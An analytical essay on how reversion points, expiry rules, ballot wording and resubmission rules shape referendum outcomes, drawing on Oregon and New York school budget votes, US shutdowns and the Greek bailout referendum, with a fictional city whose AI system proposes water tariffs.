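If each proposal that passes becomes the reversion point for the next vote, a proposer who can make several in a row can use earlier proposals to change what happens if voters reject later ones. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) study this in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, with one proposer and a fixed number of votes. Only the policy left after the last vote takes effect. All preferences are known, and voters think ahead to the last round. The proposer can adapt each proposal to earlier results but can't commit in advance to later ones.

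Their example has four policies and, in its smallest version, three voters:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Suppose Z is the law now. All three voters prefer it to W, so the proposer cannot get W in a single vote. But two voters prefer Y to Z, two prefer X to Y, and two prefer W to X. With three rounds, the proposer can offer Y, then X, then W, and win each time.

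This works on voters who look ahead as well as on those who consider only the current vote. In the first round, voters who look ahead know that accepting Y will lead to W, and that rejecting it leaves two more rounds, which are enough for the proposer to get from Z to Y and then to X. They are therefore choosing between W and X as the final outcome, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W. All three would prefer to keep Z, but they can't trust one another to keep rejecting proposals, because voters 2 and 3 would accept Y in the last round.

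Ali and colleagues show that, given enough rounds, the proposer gets its favourite policy from any starting point if and only if every other policy has an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer to it. They call such a decision "manipulable". The original reversion point then gives voters no protection, whether it is harsh or mild.

A budget that varies only in size is usually not manipulable. If the median voter wants 100 and the reversion point is 60, the proposer can get 140 in one vote, but the median voter will then reject anything higher, however many more rounds are held. Decisions with two dimensions are usually not manipulable either, but in the standard models those with three or more almost always are. If the proposer can also offer payments to particular groups, any decision becomes manipulable unless somebody has a personal veto. Under majority rule this takes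 only three rounds, and the proposer does not have to end up making the payments.

A proposer can therefore gain by combining the water charge with unrelated matters, such as parking fees and library hours, even if everyone is content with the current fees and hours. Requiring each proposal to cover only one subject might protect voters more than a milder reversion point would.

The result requires a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models without a last round, in which the proposer is severely limited because a decision can always be reopened. A proposer does best with a moderate number of rounds and has a reason to create a deadline if there is no natural one.

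## Choosing between the old law, expiry and last year's budget

An expiry date means something new has to pass before the existing law runs out. Under an old-law rule, the existing law stays in force until it is replaced, so nobody has to act. A third rule, common for budgets, lets a government collect or spend the same amount as last year until voters or legislators approve something else.

| Rule | What it protects | Whom it favours | How it fails | First sign of failure |
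|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old law | People who planned around the existing law | Anyone content with that law | The law stays in force after conditions have changed | Officials rely on exemptions and emergency measures |
| Expiry | The public, against laws that have lost support | The proposer if people need the law, its opponents if they don't | The law lapses and nothing replaces it | Legislators pass short extensions just before the deadline |
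| Last year's budget | Services that are already running | Those who want less spending, when costs are rising | The same money buys less every year | Officials spend reserves and postpone repairs |

### Oregon's schools before 1987

Oregon is a useful test because its school districts had something close to an expiry rule until 1987, then switched to last year's budget as the reversion point.

Before the switch, most districts had a "tax base", the amount of property tax they could collect without a vote. It grew by 6 per cent a year from a 1916 starting point, unless local voters approved a new base. Other districts, 100 out of 303 according to Mathis's *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (1989), had no tax base and needed a vote every year to collect any property tax. The Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures*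 (1985) explains why these votes were so risky. Property tax had to fill the gap between a district's budget and its other income, and school boards, unlike cities, could impose no other tax. Suppose a district has a budget of $10 million and gets $4 million from the state and from timber sales, so it needs $6 million in property tax. If the other income falls by $1 million, the board has to ask for 17 per cent more tax to run the same schools.

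The effect of a No vote depended on where people lived. Portland's tax base was so high that its board usually held no vote. Other districts had no base, or one too low to open the schools, and in a few districts failed votes closed schools for months. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, report that districts which held no vote spent over 99 per cent of what they could spend without one. Those boards could have spent less, but almost none did, which supports the assumption that school boards generally want more money than they have.

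Ladha and colleagues measured how much the threat of closure was worth to a school board, using the budgets that 111 Oregon districts put to a vote for the school year 1971–72. They allowed for differences in family income, in the number of students per family and in what an extra dollar of school spending cost a household in tax. They estimated that a district couldn't keep its schools open on less than $211 per student, when the average first proposal was $957. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets about 14 per cent higher than districts just above it.

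The estimate is fairly rough. Its standard error implies a range from about 4 to 25 per cent, and the line could be from about $135 to $290. The line applies to the reversion point as voters perceived it, which left out nearly all state aid. Still, the effect is unlikely to be zero, and it has the sign the agenda-setter model predicts.

The rest of the result fits the model less well. If the largest budget that can pass is 2*m* − *q*, proposals should fall steadily as the reversion point rises. Above the $211 line, however, a reversion point 10 per cent higher went with proposals about 1.8 per cent higher, and at a reversion point of about $430 per student, proposals were as large as just below the line. The theory allows this when turnout is uncertain. A simpler explanation is that towns which liked spending on schools had also voted themselves larger tax bases. That would make it hard to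 learn anything from the slope, but it can't easily explain the jump at the line, because the districts with the smallest bases would then have proposed lower budgets, and they proposed higher ones.

So the Oregon figures are decent evidence that a threat to close the schools raises proposed spending, but poor evidence that each small worsening of the reversion point does. A school with half the money it needs to open stays closed, just as it would with none. For the fictional city, this suggests that the important thing is to guarantee enough money to run the pumps. Beyond that, what the AI system can get voters to accept probably depends much less on whether a rejected tariff leaves the utility with slightly more than this minimum or slightly less than last year's budget.

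In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that both the median voter's preferences and decisions by boards and administrators affected spending.

### The Oregon safety net

After voters had rejected several constitutional amendments, the legislature tried to prevent school closures by ordinary law. From 1979 it made school boards split their tax request into two ballots. Ballot A covered the tax of a base year plus an allowance for growth, which was usually enough to keep the schools open, and ballot B covered anything above that. Voters could then reject B without risking a closure. To encourage them to approve A, the state paid part of homeowners' tax under A but none under B.

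The Oregon Legislative Revenue Office says this was in some ways too successful. Property tax levies rose by 17.5 per cent in 1980 and 20.5 per cent in 1981, a recession began, and the state could no longer pay the subsidy. The threat of closures came back. Splitting the question was probably a good idea, but the subsidy made a Yes vote look cheaper to homeowners than it was.

In May 1987 Oregon voters amended the state constitution to create what people called the safety net. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)* records that 55.5 per cent voted for it. A school district no longer needed a vote to collect as much property tax for its running costs as it had the year before. If its schools were in danger of closing, the board had to collect that amount and cut the budget to fit it.

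Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, compared the years before 1987, when the reversion point was often zero or very low, with 1987 to 1990, when it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. They found that this safety net sharply limited a board's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with something worse. This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison because a change in state law moved the reversion point for many districts at once, regardless of what their voters thought about schools. The finding is also consistent with Romer and Rosenthal's advice in 1978 to keep the reversion point above zero.

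Problems with the safety net appeared within two years. In May 1989 Mathis reported that 48 districts were relying on it. The worst off may have been Josephine County, which had 5,600 students and $800,000 less revenue than two years earlier. It had laid off 65 employees and had no music, art or physical education teachers. It stopped all its school buses for a time, then restored them only for children who lived at least five miles away. State officials found eight districts that had spent their cash reserves to stay open, and created a new category for them, "All Options Exhausted".

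A frozen tax levy buys less each year as prices rise, about 7.5 per cent less after two years of 4 per cent inflation. Freezing the levy also doesn't freeze a district's total income, since state aid and timber money can fall at the same time. That is presumably part of what happened in Josephine County, and the fictional city has the same problem in a dry year. "Last year's budget" can mean last year's tax rate, tax revenue or spending, so the rule has to specify which.

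Voters had a chance to end the freeze in May 1989, when the legislature proposed new tax bases that would grow by up to 6 per cent a year. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*, 58.9 per cent voted against the proposal. The arrangement then lost most of its importance. *A Brief History of Oregon Property Taxation* (2009) describes how a 1990 ballot measure limited tax rates and cut them by an average of 51 per cent over five years, and a second measure in 1997 replaced most levies with permanent rates.

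### New York's contingency budget

New York had chosen a milder rule long before. In the 1970s, if voters rejected a school budget, the board could adopt a "contingency" budget, which paid for teachers, administrators and other ordinary expenses but might leave out things such as interschool sports. According to a 1979 state review quoted by Romer and colleagues, one purpose was to avoid the closures that had followed failed votes in other states.

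Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in 1975–76. Voters rejected the first proposal in 142 of them, and 60 ended up with a contingency budget. After allowing for differences in local demand, the study found that these 60 did not spend noticeably less than the others.

The model predicts the New York result even if the reversion rule had a large effect, so the result does not show that the rule made no difference. Suppose the median voter in two districts wants to spend 100. In the first, the contingency budget would be 105. Nothing higher can pass, so the board takes the 105. In the second, the contingency budget would be 95, and the board can get voters to approve 105. Both districts spend 105, although voters rejected the proposal in the first and approved it in the second. Measuring the rule's effect would require comparing districts with high and low contingency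 budgets, but nobody could observe what the contingency budget would have been in a district that passed its proposal.

Most boards seemed to want to avoid contingency. Only 22 of the 142 accepted it after the first defeat, and the rest tried again.

Voters rejected first proposals far more often in large districts, turning down 33 of 71 in districts with over 6,000 students and 75 of 362 in those with under 3,000. Perhaps boards in large districts are greedier, or perhaps their voters disagree more with one another, so even a moderate budget wins narrowly. Romer and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of the difference.

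Under the rule of the 1970s, officials interpreted "ordinary expenses" so generously that a district could raise its taxes and spending after voters had rejected its budget. The Oregon legislature's first proposal for a safety net, which failed in the late 1970s, guarded against this. After two failed votes, a district could have collected the previous year's levy plus 6 per cent, but never more than the amount voters had just refused. Any rule that lets the reversion point grow needs a similar cap, because otherwise a proposer may do better when voters reject its proposal.

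New York is much stricter now. Observer Today's *Randolph budget defeated other plans pass* (2026) describes a state limit under which a district can raise its property tax by 2 per cent or the rate of inflation, whichever is lower, unless 60 per cent of voters approve more. WKBW's *Voters in five WNY school districts rejected proposed budgets* explains that after a defeat the board can revise the budget, put the same one to a second vote or adopt a contingency budget. After a second defeat, it must adopt a contingency budget. According to longform.social, one district warned its voters in 2026 that a contingency budget would keep its tax levy at the previous year's $127.55 million. The district would have to make $2.1 million of cuts, probably lay off staff, stop buying most equipment and end free community use of its buildings, but its schools would still open.

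Voters approve nearly all school budgets under this rule. NYSUT's *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (2026), a fact sheet from the state's teachers' union, reports that 645 budgets passed in May 2026 and 29 failed. The year before, 654 passed and 24 failed, according to NYSUT's *96.5% Passage Rate for School Budgets* (2025). Requests that needed 60 per cent of the vote passed much less often, 26 out of 40 in 2026 and 25 out of 42 in 2025. By the end of June 2026, after the second votes, only five districts had no approved budget (NYSUT, 2026).

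The high pass rate is little evidence of how satisfied voters are. If rejection freezes the levy at 100, a proposal of 102 passes as long as the median voter wants at least 101, so the pass rate would be the same whether she wanted 101 or 110. Observer Today also reports that 352 districts, more than half, planned the largest tax increase allowed without 60 per cent approval. Proposers who always want more would do that, but so would reluctant ones whose costs were rising faster than 2 per cent.

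Romer and colleagues used their 1975–76 data to estimate the effect of requiring a 60 per cent majority for every budget. Average spending fell by about 5 per cent in their simulation. It barely changed in small districts that passed their budgets easily, but fell by 17 per cent in one large district. New York's present rule is less strict because it requires a 60 per cent majority only for increases above the limit.

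The defeats of 2026 show the rule working more or less as its designers must have hoped. WIBX 950's *Rome, West Canada Valley Adopt New School Budgets* reports that West Canada Valley asked for a 15 per cent tax increase and lost, then asked for 9 per cent and won by 460 votes to 221. Randolph asked for the largest increase in the state and lost. The Post-Journal's *Randolph voters defeat budget in revote* (2026) reports that its revised budget did better but also failed, so the district has an austerity budget for 2026–27. In Lyndonville, according to WKBW, voters rejected the budget by 172 to 129 but could still approve a new school bus the same day, by 170 to 129, because it was a separate question.

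### When the deadline passes without agreement

School boards can usually find a budget that a majority prefers to the alternative. Expiry is more dangerous when two sides must both consent and neither can easily make an offer the other will accept.

The US Congress has to approve funding for much of the federal government every year by 1 October, when the financial year begins. Until 1980 most agencies kept working when Congress was late. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti then concluded that a much older law against spending money without approval required them to stop, and in 1981 he set out exceptions for work such as protecting life and property. His 1980 opinion meant that a missed deadline, which had previously caused little disruption, would now shut down the government, though Congress had not voted on the change.

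The longest shutdown so far lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025. Democrats in the Senate refused to approve funding unless Congress also extended some health insurance subsidies that were about to expire, and Republicans refused to link the two. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in late October that a six-week shutdown would permanently cost the economy about $11 billion. It expected a much larger initial loss of output, most of which the economy would recover once the government reopened.

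Eleven billion dollars is only about 0.04 per cent of what the United States produces in a year, but that total doesn't show who bore the cost. Hundreds of thousands of federal employees went without pay until the shutdown ended, and in November many of the roughly 42 million people who receive federal food benefits got them late or only in part. None of these people could end the dispute. The politicians responsible for settling it were able to wait, and each side had reason to hope that public anger would make the other give in first.

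Even after that experience, the two sides did not agree in time the next year, and parts of the government lost their funding again on 31 January 2026.

### The case for and against automatic continuing budgets

An automatic continuing budget would keep agencies running at last year's funding levels whenever Congress missed its deadline. The best argument for it is that a shutdown hurts people who did not cause it. Much like the safety net in Oregon, it would also remove a threat that either side can use to win concessions on unrelated matters.

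Opponents object that Congress might then never pass a proper budget, because members who liked last year's could keep it by refusing to negotiate. Spain's constitution has a rule of this kind, and in 2025 the Spanish government was still using its 2023 budget. A continued budget keeps funding programmes that have finished and provides no money for new ones, while inflation gradually reduces the real value of the rest.

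US senators have made two proposals meant to keep some pressure on Congress. Rob Portman's would have continued last year's funding but cut it by 1 per cent after 120 days and by another 1 per cent every 90 days after that. James Lankford and Maggie Hassan proposed extensions of two weeks at a time, during which members of Congress would have to stay in Washington and could do little other business.

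Portman's version favours a party that wants to cut spending by 3 per cent, because that party can get the cut by refusing to agree for 300 days. Lankford and Hassan's proposal is better in this respect, because it makes delay unpleasant for the people responsible without favouring either side's policy. It's unclear whether losing a few weekends at home would be enough to make them agree.

The argument for automatic continuation is stronger for a citizen veto than for Congress, because legislators can negotiate before the deadline and voters can't. A shutdown after a referendum would put pressure on people who had no way to change the proposal. That pressure should fall on the proposer, since only the proposer can write a better proposal.

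### Expiring laws outside the budget

Expiry dates are also common in laws unrelated to a yearly budget. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or with one another. It expired on 30 September 2025. Members of both parties had wanted to renew it, but Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, wanted changes that others opposed. The law that ended the government shutdown in November revived it only until 30 January 2026.

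Under an old-law rule, the act would have stayed in force unless Paul won a majority to change it. But because the act had an expiry date, he could endanger it by delaying its renewal. Expiry therefore gives power to whoever controls the timetable as well as to whoever writes the text, and a law with broad support can lapse because no vote is held in time.

The health insurance subsidies in the shutdown dispute also expired, at the end of 2025, but the smaller subsidies of an earlier law remained. Those stopped at incomes of four times the federal poverty line, so people below that limit went back to the old law's subsidies, while people above it lost their whole subsidy.

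### Does the old-law rule entrench bad law?

The main objection to old-law rules is that they give existing law an advantage it may not deserve. A law may have passed long ago, under different conditions and with different voters, yet anyone who wants to replace it has to win a majority, while its supporters only have to block that majority.

An old-law rule protected Oregon's tax base system itself. Changing the system required a constitutional amendment, and if voters rejected one, the system stayed as it was. In the seven years starting in 1969, voters rejected three proposals to update the bases, according to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office. They also rejected the first proposed safety net, by 252,061 votes to 112,570. As a result, a formula dating from 1916 could still determine whether a school opened in 1986.

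One of the three proposals came with a new sales tax, and voters worried about higher taxes and losing local control. Those worries may explain why they voted no. But a majority can prefer the old law to a particular replacement without liking the old law. It may prefer a different replacement that hasn't been offered yet, and only the proposer can offer one.

The same rule also protected Oregon's schools from several proposals that would have severely limited property tax rates without giving schools another source of money. Two of them, in 1982 and 1984, failed with more than 49 per cent of the vote. An old-law rule makes sudden changes harder in every direction, and a designer who expects most new proposals to be good may be wrong.

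An old law can come up for a vote regularly without expiring. In 1977 the Oregon legislature required any district that collected more than its tax base in an odd-numbered year to ask voters for a new base in the following even-numbered year. If voters rejected the new base, the old one stayed. The requirement took effect in 1980, and the number of districts that could operate within their tax base rose from about 30 in 1978–79 to 171 in 1985–86. The state's tax subsidy, which also applied to new bases, must have contributed to the increase. But many outdated bases changed without the legislature threatening to leave districts with no money.

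Compulsory votes won't help if the majority likes the old law and someone else suffers from it, like the village downstream from the fictional city. Expiry wouldn't reliably help the village either, since the same majority could renew the law. But if a law is merely out of date, a compulsory vote achieves most of what people want from an expiry date. The city could require the AI system to propose a new water tariff every four years, and could keep charging 2 francs until a proposal passed.

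## Telling voters what a No will do

A voter compares the proposal with the policy she expects if it fails, called the perceived reversion point. This may differ from the legal reversion point, which is the policy that will actually take effect. The formula 2*m* − *q* predicts her vote only if *q* is the perceived reversion point.

Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 100 and the law would set the budget at 60 after a No. The budget the proposer can get passed depends on what the voter believes a No would do.

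| Budget she expects after a No | Largest budget she accepts | Its distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 80 |
| 60 (correct) | 140 | 40 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 |

A voter who is too pessimistic about what a No will do may approve a budget of 180, even though a No would have left her much closer to her ideal. This can't happen to a voter who knows the reversion point. If she is too optimistic and the proposer knows it, her mistake helps her, because the proposer has to ask for less. But if the proposer doesn't know and asks for 130, she votes No because she expects 90. She gets 60, which is worse for her than 130.

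A proposer who wants to spend more therefore gains when voters exaggerate the harm of a No, and has no reason to correct them.

Voters may also try to infer the reversion point from the proposal. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, models a vote in which only the proposer knows what a No will lead to. Any take-it-or-leave-it proposal may then give voters information, and the proposer chooses it with this in mind. If the fictional city's AI system proposed 4 francs, voters might conclude that the old tariff really was about to expire, or that the system had chosen that figure to make them think so.

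### The state aid that Oregon voters overlooked

State aid, which averaged about $229 per student in 1971–72, was part of the money an Oregon school district could fall back on after a No. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters failed to take about 97 per cent of this aid into account. The margin of error is wide enough that voters may have noticed up to two fifths of it, but the data clearly rule out that they knew about all of it. Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal had found nearly the same figure in *Asymmetric information and agenda control* (1982), using a simpler model of spending alone.

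The average first proposal was $957 per student, with about $729 coming from local sources and the rest from aid. A voter who overlooks the aid thinks the schools will cost $729 per student. If she wants to spend that much, she approves the proposal, and the schools receive the aid as well. Had she known about the aid, she might have insisted on lower local taxes. Ladha and colleagues calculate that overlooking the aid made proposals about 30 per cent higher.

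Overlooking the aid also made a No look worse to voters. The average district would still have had about $487 per student after a No, but voters perceived only about $265. In many districts the perceived amount was below $211, the level below which proposals were about 14 per cent higher. If voters had counted the aid, the amount would have been above $211 in nearly all districts.

It's less clear that ignorance caused this extra 14 per cent. Since the $211 leaves out the aid, a typical district at the line had about $440 per student, still less than half the average budget. If schools couldn't open on $440, voters who feared a closure were right, even though they misjudged the amount.

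The 97 per cent figure is also indirect evidence, because the researchers inferred it from the budgets and did not ask voters what they knew. Anything else that made boards add state aid to local spending, instead of using it to cut taxes, would produce a similar one.

### The Greek bailout referendum

On 5 July 2015 Greeks voted on conditions that the country's creditors had set for extending its bailout, an international rescue loan. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras had called the referendum eight days earlier and recommended a No. The bailout expired on 30 June, before the vote, so a No could no longer preserve it.

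Tsipras's government argued that a No would strengthen its position and lead to better terms. The moderate opposition parties and several European politicians argued that it would force Greece out of the euro. Voters were therefore choosing between the creditors' terms and either better terms or a new currency, depending on which side they believed.

Walter, Dinas and colleagues (2018), in *Non-cooperation by popular vote*, surveyed 989 people by telephone the day before Greece's 2015 bailout referendum. About 58 per cent expected new negotiations after a No, 27 per cent expected Greece to leave the euro, and 15 per cent gave no answer. Three quarters wanted to keep the euro, including 61 per cent of those who intended to vote No, so most No voters were not trying to leave it.

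To separate expectations from party loyalty, Walter and colleagues matched each person who expected an exit with someone who did not, but who had voted for the same party, held the same view of the euro and was otherwise almost identical. Those who expected an exit were 30 to 32 percentage points less likely to vote No. Expectations mattered mostly among people who wanted to keep the euro. Compared with those who had no clear expectation, they were about 38 points more likely to vote No if they expected new negotiations, and 23 points less likely if they expected an exit.

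Matching can't show whether the expectation or the vote came first. Someone who had already decided to vote No might adopt the prediction that made a No look sensible. Jurado, Konstantinidis and Walter (2015), in *Why Greeks voted the way they did in the bailout referendum*, report from the same survey that most Yes supporters expected an exit after a No and few No supporters did, a pattern that would appear whichever came first.

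The closure of Greek banks during the campaign gives better evidence that expectations changed votes. On 28 June the European Central Bank refused to increase its emergency funding for the banks, and that evening the government decided to close them. Using 33 opinion polls, Walter and colleagues found that support for a Yes then rose by about 10 points. In their own survey, 12.3 per cent of voters said the closure had moved them to a Yes and 3.8 per cent said it had moved them to a No. People who had changed their minds because of the closure were almost 20 points less likely to expect new negotiations.

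The 10-point figure is approximate, because the polls from before the closure cover two days at most and Greece also defaulted on a loan from the International Monetary Fund that week.

The No side won with 61.3 per cent. Neither prediction was quite right, because Greece kept the euro and got new negotiations, but not better terms. A post about the survey on a London School of Economics blog calls the agreement of 12 July "admittedly harsh". A month before the vote, estimates of what Greece would need from a third bailout ranged from 30 to 50 billion euros. By 12 July the figure was about 90 billion. Walter and colleagues attribute the increase to the economic damage from the creditors' decisions during the campaign.

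### The Brexit referendum

In the British referendum on membership of the European Union in June 2016, voters knew roughly what staying in would mean, but the proposed change, leaving, could mean anything from a close trading relationship to no agreement at all. The Center for Civic Design's *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence* praises the question for taking only 16 words. The question was easy to read, but it did not say what policy would follow a vote to leave.

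Voters on both sides again relied on their own expectations of what leaving would mean. In a poll that Walter and colleagues reproduce, Remain voters were more likely than Leave voters to think that Britain would lose full access to the EU's single market. Leave won with 52 per cent of the vote, but no particular way of leaving had majority support, so Parliament rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times in 2019.

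The fictional city would have the same problem if it asked only whether to change the water tariff. The voter whose ideal charge is 2.20 francs might vote Yes hoping for 2.20, and then have to pay 3. A citizen veto avoids this as long as citizens vote on a finished text, but the effect of a No remains uncertain.

### Putting the reversion point on the ballot

Oregon's ballots describe what will happen if voters reject a state measure. The Oregon Legislature's *Initiative and Referendum* (2023), a chapter of state law, requires this statement to be "simple and understandable" and at most 25 words long. It also requires a matching statement about approval, and the two must use the same terms as far as practical. The statement about rejection must not mislead voters into thinking that approval would repeal an existing law when it wouldn't.

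Courts enforce these rules. In *Wolf v. Myers* (2007), the Oregon Supreme Court sent a ballot title about property tax elections back to the attorney general because it broke the rules in two ways.

The same section does not require a statement of what a No vote would do on local measures. This gap is strange, because a No in local school votes could have a more drastic effect than keeping the old law.

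New York's rule for school budgets is closer to what the fictional city needs. The New York State Senate's *Vote on school district budgets* requires each district to mail voters a notice at least six days before the vote. The notice compares total spending and the tax levy under the proposed budget with those under a projected contingency budget. It separates the comparison into programme, capital and administrative costs, and states the assumptions behind the projection.

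But the district that writes the projection also proposes the budget. It can't exaggerate much about taxes, because the state law published by the New York State Senate bars a contingency budget from raising the tax levy above the previous year's. It has more freedom to choose which cuts to warn about.

Someone other than the proposer should therefore estimate what a No would cost. Oregon has a committee that estimates the financial impact of state measures, and courts can review its procedures. The city could set up a similar committee to estimate the effects of both a Yes and a No.

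The city should also set the reversion point before the campaign starts, and nobody should be able to change it until the vote is over. The Greek creditors, who wanted a Yes, were able to make a No look more dangerous a week before the vote. A city council would have similar power if it could announce in the last week that a No would also close the swimming pools.

Standard wording can be wrong. The Center for Civic Design suggests "A vote AGAINST means there will be no changes to the current law". That is correct under an old-law rule but false under an expiry rule. For the water tariff, the two statements might read:

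- Old-law rule: "A No vote keeps the present charge of 2 francs per cubic metre. A new draft may go to a vote next spring."
- Expiry rule: "A No vote ends the water charge on 31 December. The utility will have no income until voters approve a new tariff."

The ballot should also explain what a Yes will do, since a Yes does not always mean change. In California's Proposition 40 of 2012, a Yes kept the existing method of drawing Senate districts. According to the Center for Civic Design's *Ballot questions are hard to understand*, some voters probably believed they were approving a new one.

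### Whether such statements help

Voters respond when a ballot describes the current law. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues asked people about five issues, including medical marijuana and same-day voter registration, and randomly varied the information about existing law in the questions. The wording changed support by 5 to 8 percentage points and affected the least informed people most.

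The online appendix to *Status quo bias in ballot wording* reports that 78 per cent of respondents supported giving a group a right when the question did not mention the current law, but only 70 per cent did when they were told that the law denied it. Support for same-sex marriage, on which people presumably had firmer views, stayed between 81 and 83 per cent whatever the wording. Some respondents read a description of the law that was false for their own state, but excluding them did not make the effect smaller. The versions also differed in their verbs. The question on medical marijuana used "prohibit" when it described the drug's use as legal and "allow" otherwise, so the verb may explain part of the difference between those versions.

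Other experiments suggest the effect is less dependable. Robinson and Warshaw (2023), in *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, conclude that a preference for the status quo probably explains some, but not all, of the difference between opinion polls and ballot results, and that it doesn't always work in the predicted direction. Johnson (2023), in *Explaining ballot questions in plain language*, tested a voter guide in California and found that plain language was not enough unless voters also had context.

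These studies show that wording can change votes, but they don't show that telling voters what a No will do helps them vote for what they want. The case for printing such a statement is mostly theoretical, with some support from Oregon. If voters there did overlook $229 per student, a sentence giving the correct fall-back budget would have been an easy way to correct the mistake.

### When nobody knows what will follow

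An official statement can always include which law will be in force the day after a No. Where the effects of that law depend on circumstances, the statement can give a range, to avoid making a guess look reliable. Under a rule that continues last year's budget, the city's water charge after a No would be 2 francs in a normal year and 2.50 in a drought like the one described earlier, and the ballot could give both figures.

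If the result of a No vote depends on other people's decisions, the statement can include that too. In Greece, it could have explained that the old bailout had ended, the government intended to negotiate again, and the creditors had not promised better terms. All of this was true whichever side was right, and including it would have made both sides' confident predictions harder to believe.

Saying nothing can also favour the proposer. Suppose the median voter thinks a No is equally likely to leave a budget of 20 or 100, and that her dissatisfaction quadruples when a budget's distance from her ideal doubles. To avoid the risk of 20, she will accept a budget of up to about 157. If she were certain that a No would leave 60, the average of 20 and 100, she would accept only up to 140. A proposer who wants a larger budget therefore has a reason to keep the effect of a No vague.

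If the effects of a No are that unpredictable, the city should consider changing the reversion rule before it holds a vote. An old-law rule makes the effects easier to predict, because voters have already lived under the policy that a No would preserve.

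## Deciding when a rejected proposal may return

If voters reject the proposal, the fictional city keeps its old water charge of 2 francs, but the AI system may still be aiming for 3. A resubmission rule determines whether the system may ask voters again, how soon, and with what changes. A city can combine several of the main options.

| Resubmission rule | What voters gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
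| Immediate return | They can quickly correct a mistaken No | The proposer can repeat the vote until it wins |
| Waiting period | They keep the old law for a known time | It delays good and bad proposals alike |
| Required change | They get a different offer | A trivial change may be enough |
| Cap on attempts | Their No eventually becomes final | A mistaken No becomes final too |
| No adoption without a new vote | Nobody can bypass them | It doesn't limit the number of votes |

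A waiting period loses little while the old law stays in force. If a policy is worth 100 a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent, a year's delay loses 96 in present value, compared with 2,500 if the policy is lost permanently. If the old tariff has expired, causing a further loss of 300 a year, the same delay loses 385. A city with an expiry rule should therefore allow a vote on a redraft within weeks.

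A cap on redrafts costs much more, because the last rejection is final. If redrafts go to a vote every two years and each has a 60 per cent chance of passing, a rejection costs 299 on average without a cap. The average cost rises to 411 with a limit of three redrafts, 600 with two, and 1,113 with one. If the policy is harmful, rejecting it saves voters these amounts instead, so a cap makes most sense where harmful proposals are the bigger worry.

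### Repeated votes in Oregon and Michigan

Oregon let its school boards try again after voters rejected a budget, and in 1971 they could hold up to six votes on one year's budget. In the 111 districts that Ladha and colleagues studied, voters approved the first proposal in 69. Of the other 42 boards, 25 succeeded on the second try, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Every board in the sample therefore passed a budget before reaching the limit of six votes.

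Voters who rejected a budget usually faced much the same one again. Sixteen of the 42 second proposals were identical to the first, and three were higher, by less than 3 per cent. The other 23 were lower, but only ten of them by more than 2 per cent. On average, the boards cut their proposals by 1.2 per cent, from $985 per student to $973. The 17 boards that lost a second time then cut theirs from an average of $953 to $949. If the city's AI system behaved like the average Oregon board, it would propose 2.96 francs after voters rejected 3.

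In most of the 42 districts, the people who voted No delayed a budget and then got nearly all of it. These figures are relevant to the argument that a veto is defensible because it causes "only delay."

The threat of rejection may still have lowered the first proposals, but comparing first and second votes can't show this. The 69 boards that won on the first vote had asked for about $940 per student, $44 less than the boards that lost. Some may have asked for less because they feared defeat, although costs and preferences also differed between districts.

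Ladha and colleagues tested whether boards learned from the size of a defeat. On their scale, a board would score 1 if it fully corrected its mistake and 0 if it ignored the result. The estimate was 0.22, with a standard error just as large, so the boards may have corrected anywhere from none to two thirds of their mistakes. The study also found no clear sign that boards had planned to start high and come down. But it had only 42 second votes and 17 third votes, all from one year, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

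The same estimates suggest that support grew from one vote to the next even when the budget barely changed. In an average district, a first proposal that was $50 per student too high would get 44.6 per cent of the vote. If the board corrected only about a fifth of its remaining mistake before each new vote, support would still rise to 48.7 per cent at the second vote and 54.6 per cent at the third, when the budget would pass. These are predictions from a model, and the one for the third vote is based on very few districts.

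A Michigan case, which Ladha and colleagues take from a 1977 study by Rubinfeld, may explain how this happens. Voters in a school district rejected a budget, then approved an identical one at a second vote with higher turnout. Rubinfeld's survey of individual voters found that the critical difference was greater participation by women with school-age children, who tended to vote Yes. The first defeat had probably alarmed people who thought the schools might close. In some Oregon districts, the number of No votes fell even though turnout rose a lot, so some voters there may have changed sides as a closure came nearer.

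More people took part in the second Michigan vote, so it arguably represented the district better than the first. But a board that repeats the vote until it gets a Yes has an advantage unrelated to representation. Suppose an unpopular budget has a 30 per cent chance of passing at each vote because turnout varies. Its chance of passing at least once is 51 per cent with two votes and 88 per cent with six.

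### Requiring a real change

A rule requiring some change, however small, would have stopped only 16 of Oregon's 42 second proposals, while one requiring a cut of more than 2 per cent would have stopped 32.

For a tariff, the city could require each redraft to close at least a third of the gap between the rejected charge and the old one. After the defeat of 3 francs, the highest permitted proposals would be 2.67, 2.44 and 2.30 francs. The median voter accepts anything up to 2.40, so the first two would fail and the third would pass. The rule's weakness is that a proposer who knew it might start at 4 francs and plan for the required cuts.

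Such a rule is harder to write for a law with many parts. A No vote doesn't show which part voters disliked, and opponents may want opposite changes, as they did in the Swiss pension vote. A redraft could differ greatly from the original and still not address the main objection.

### Falling offers and strategic rejection

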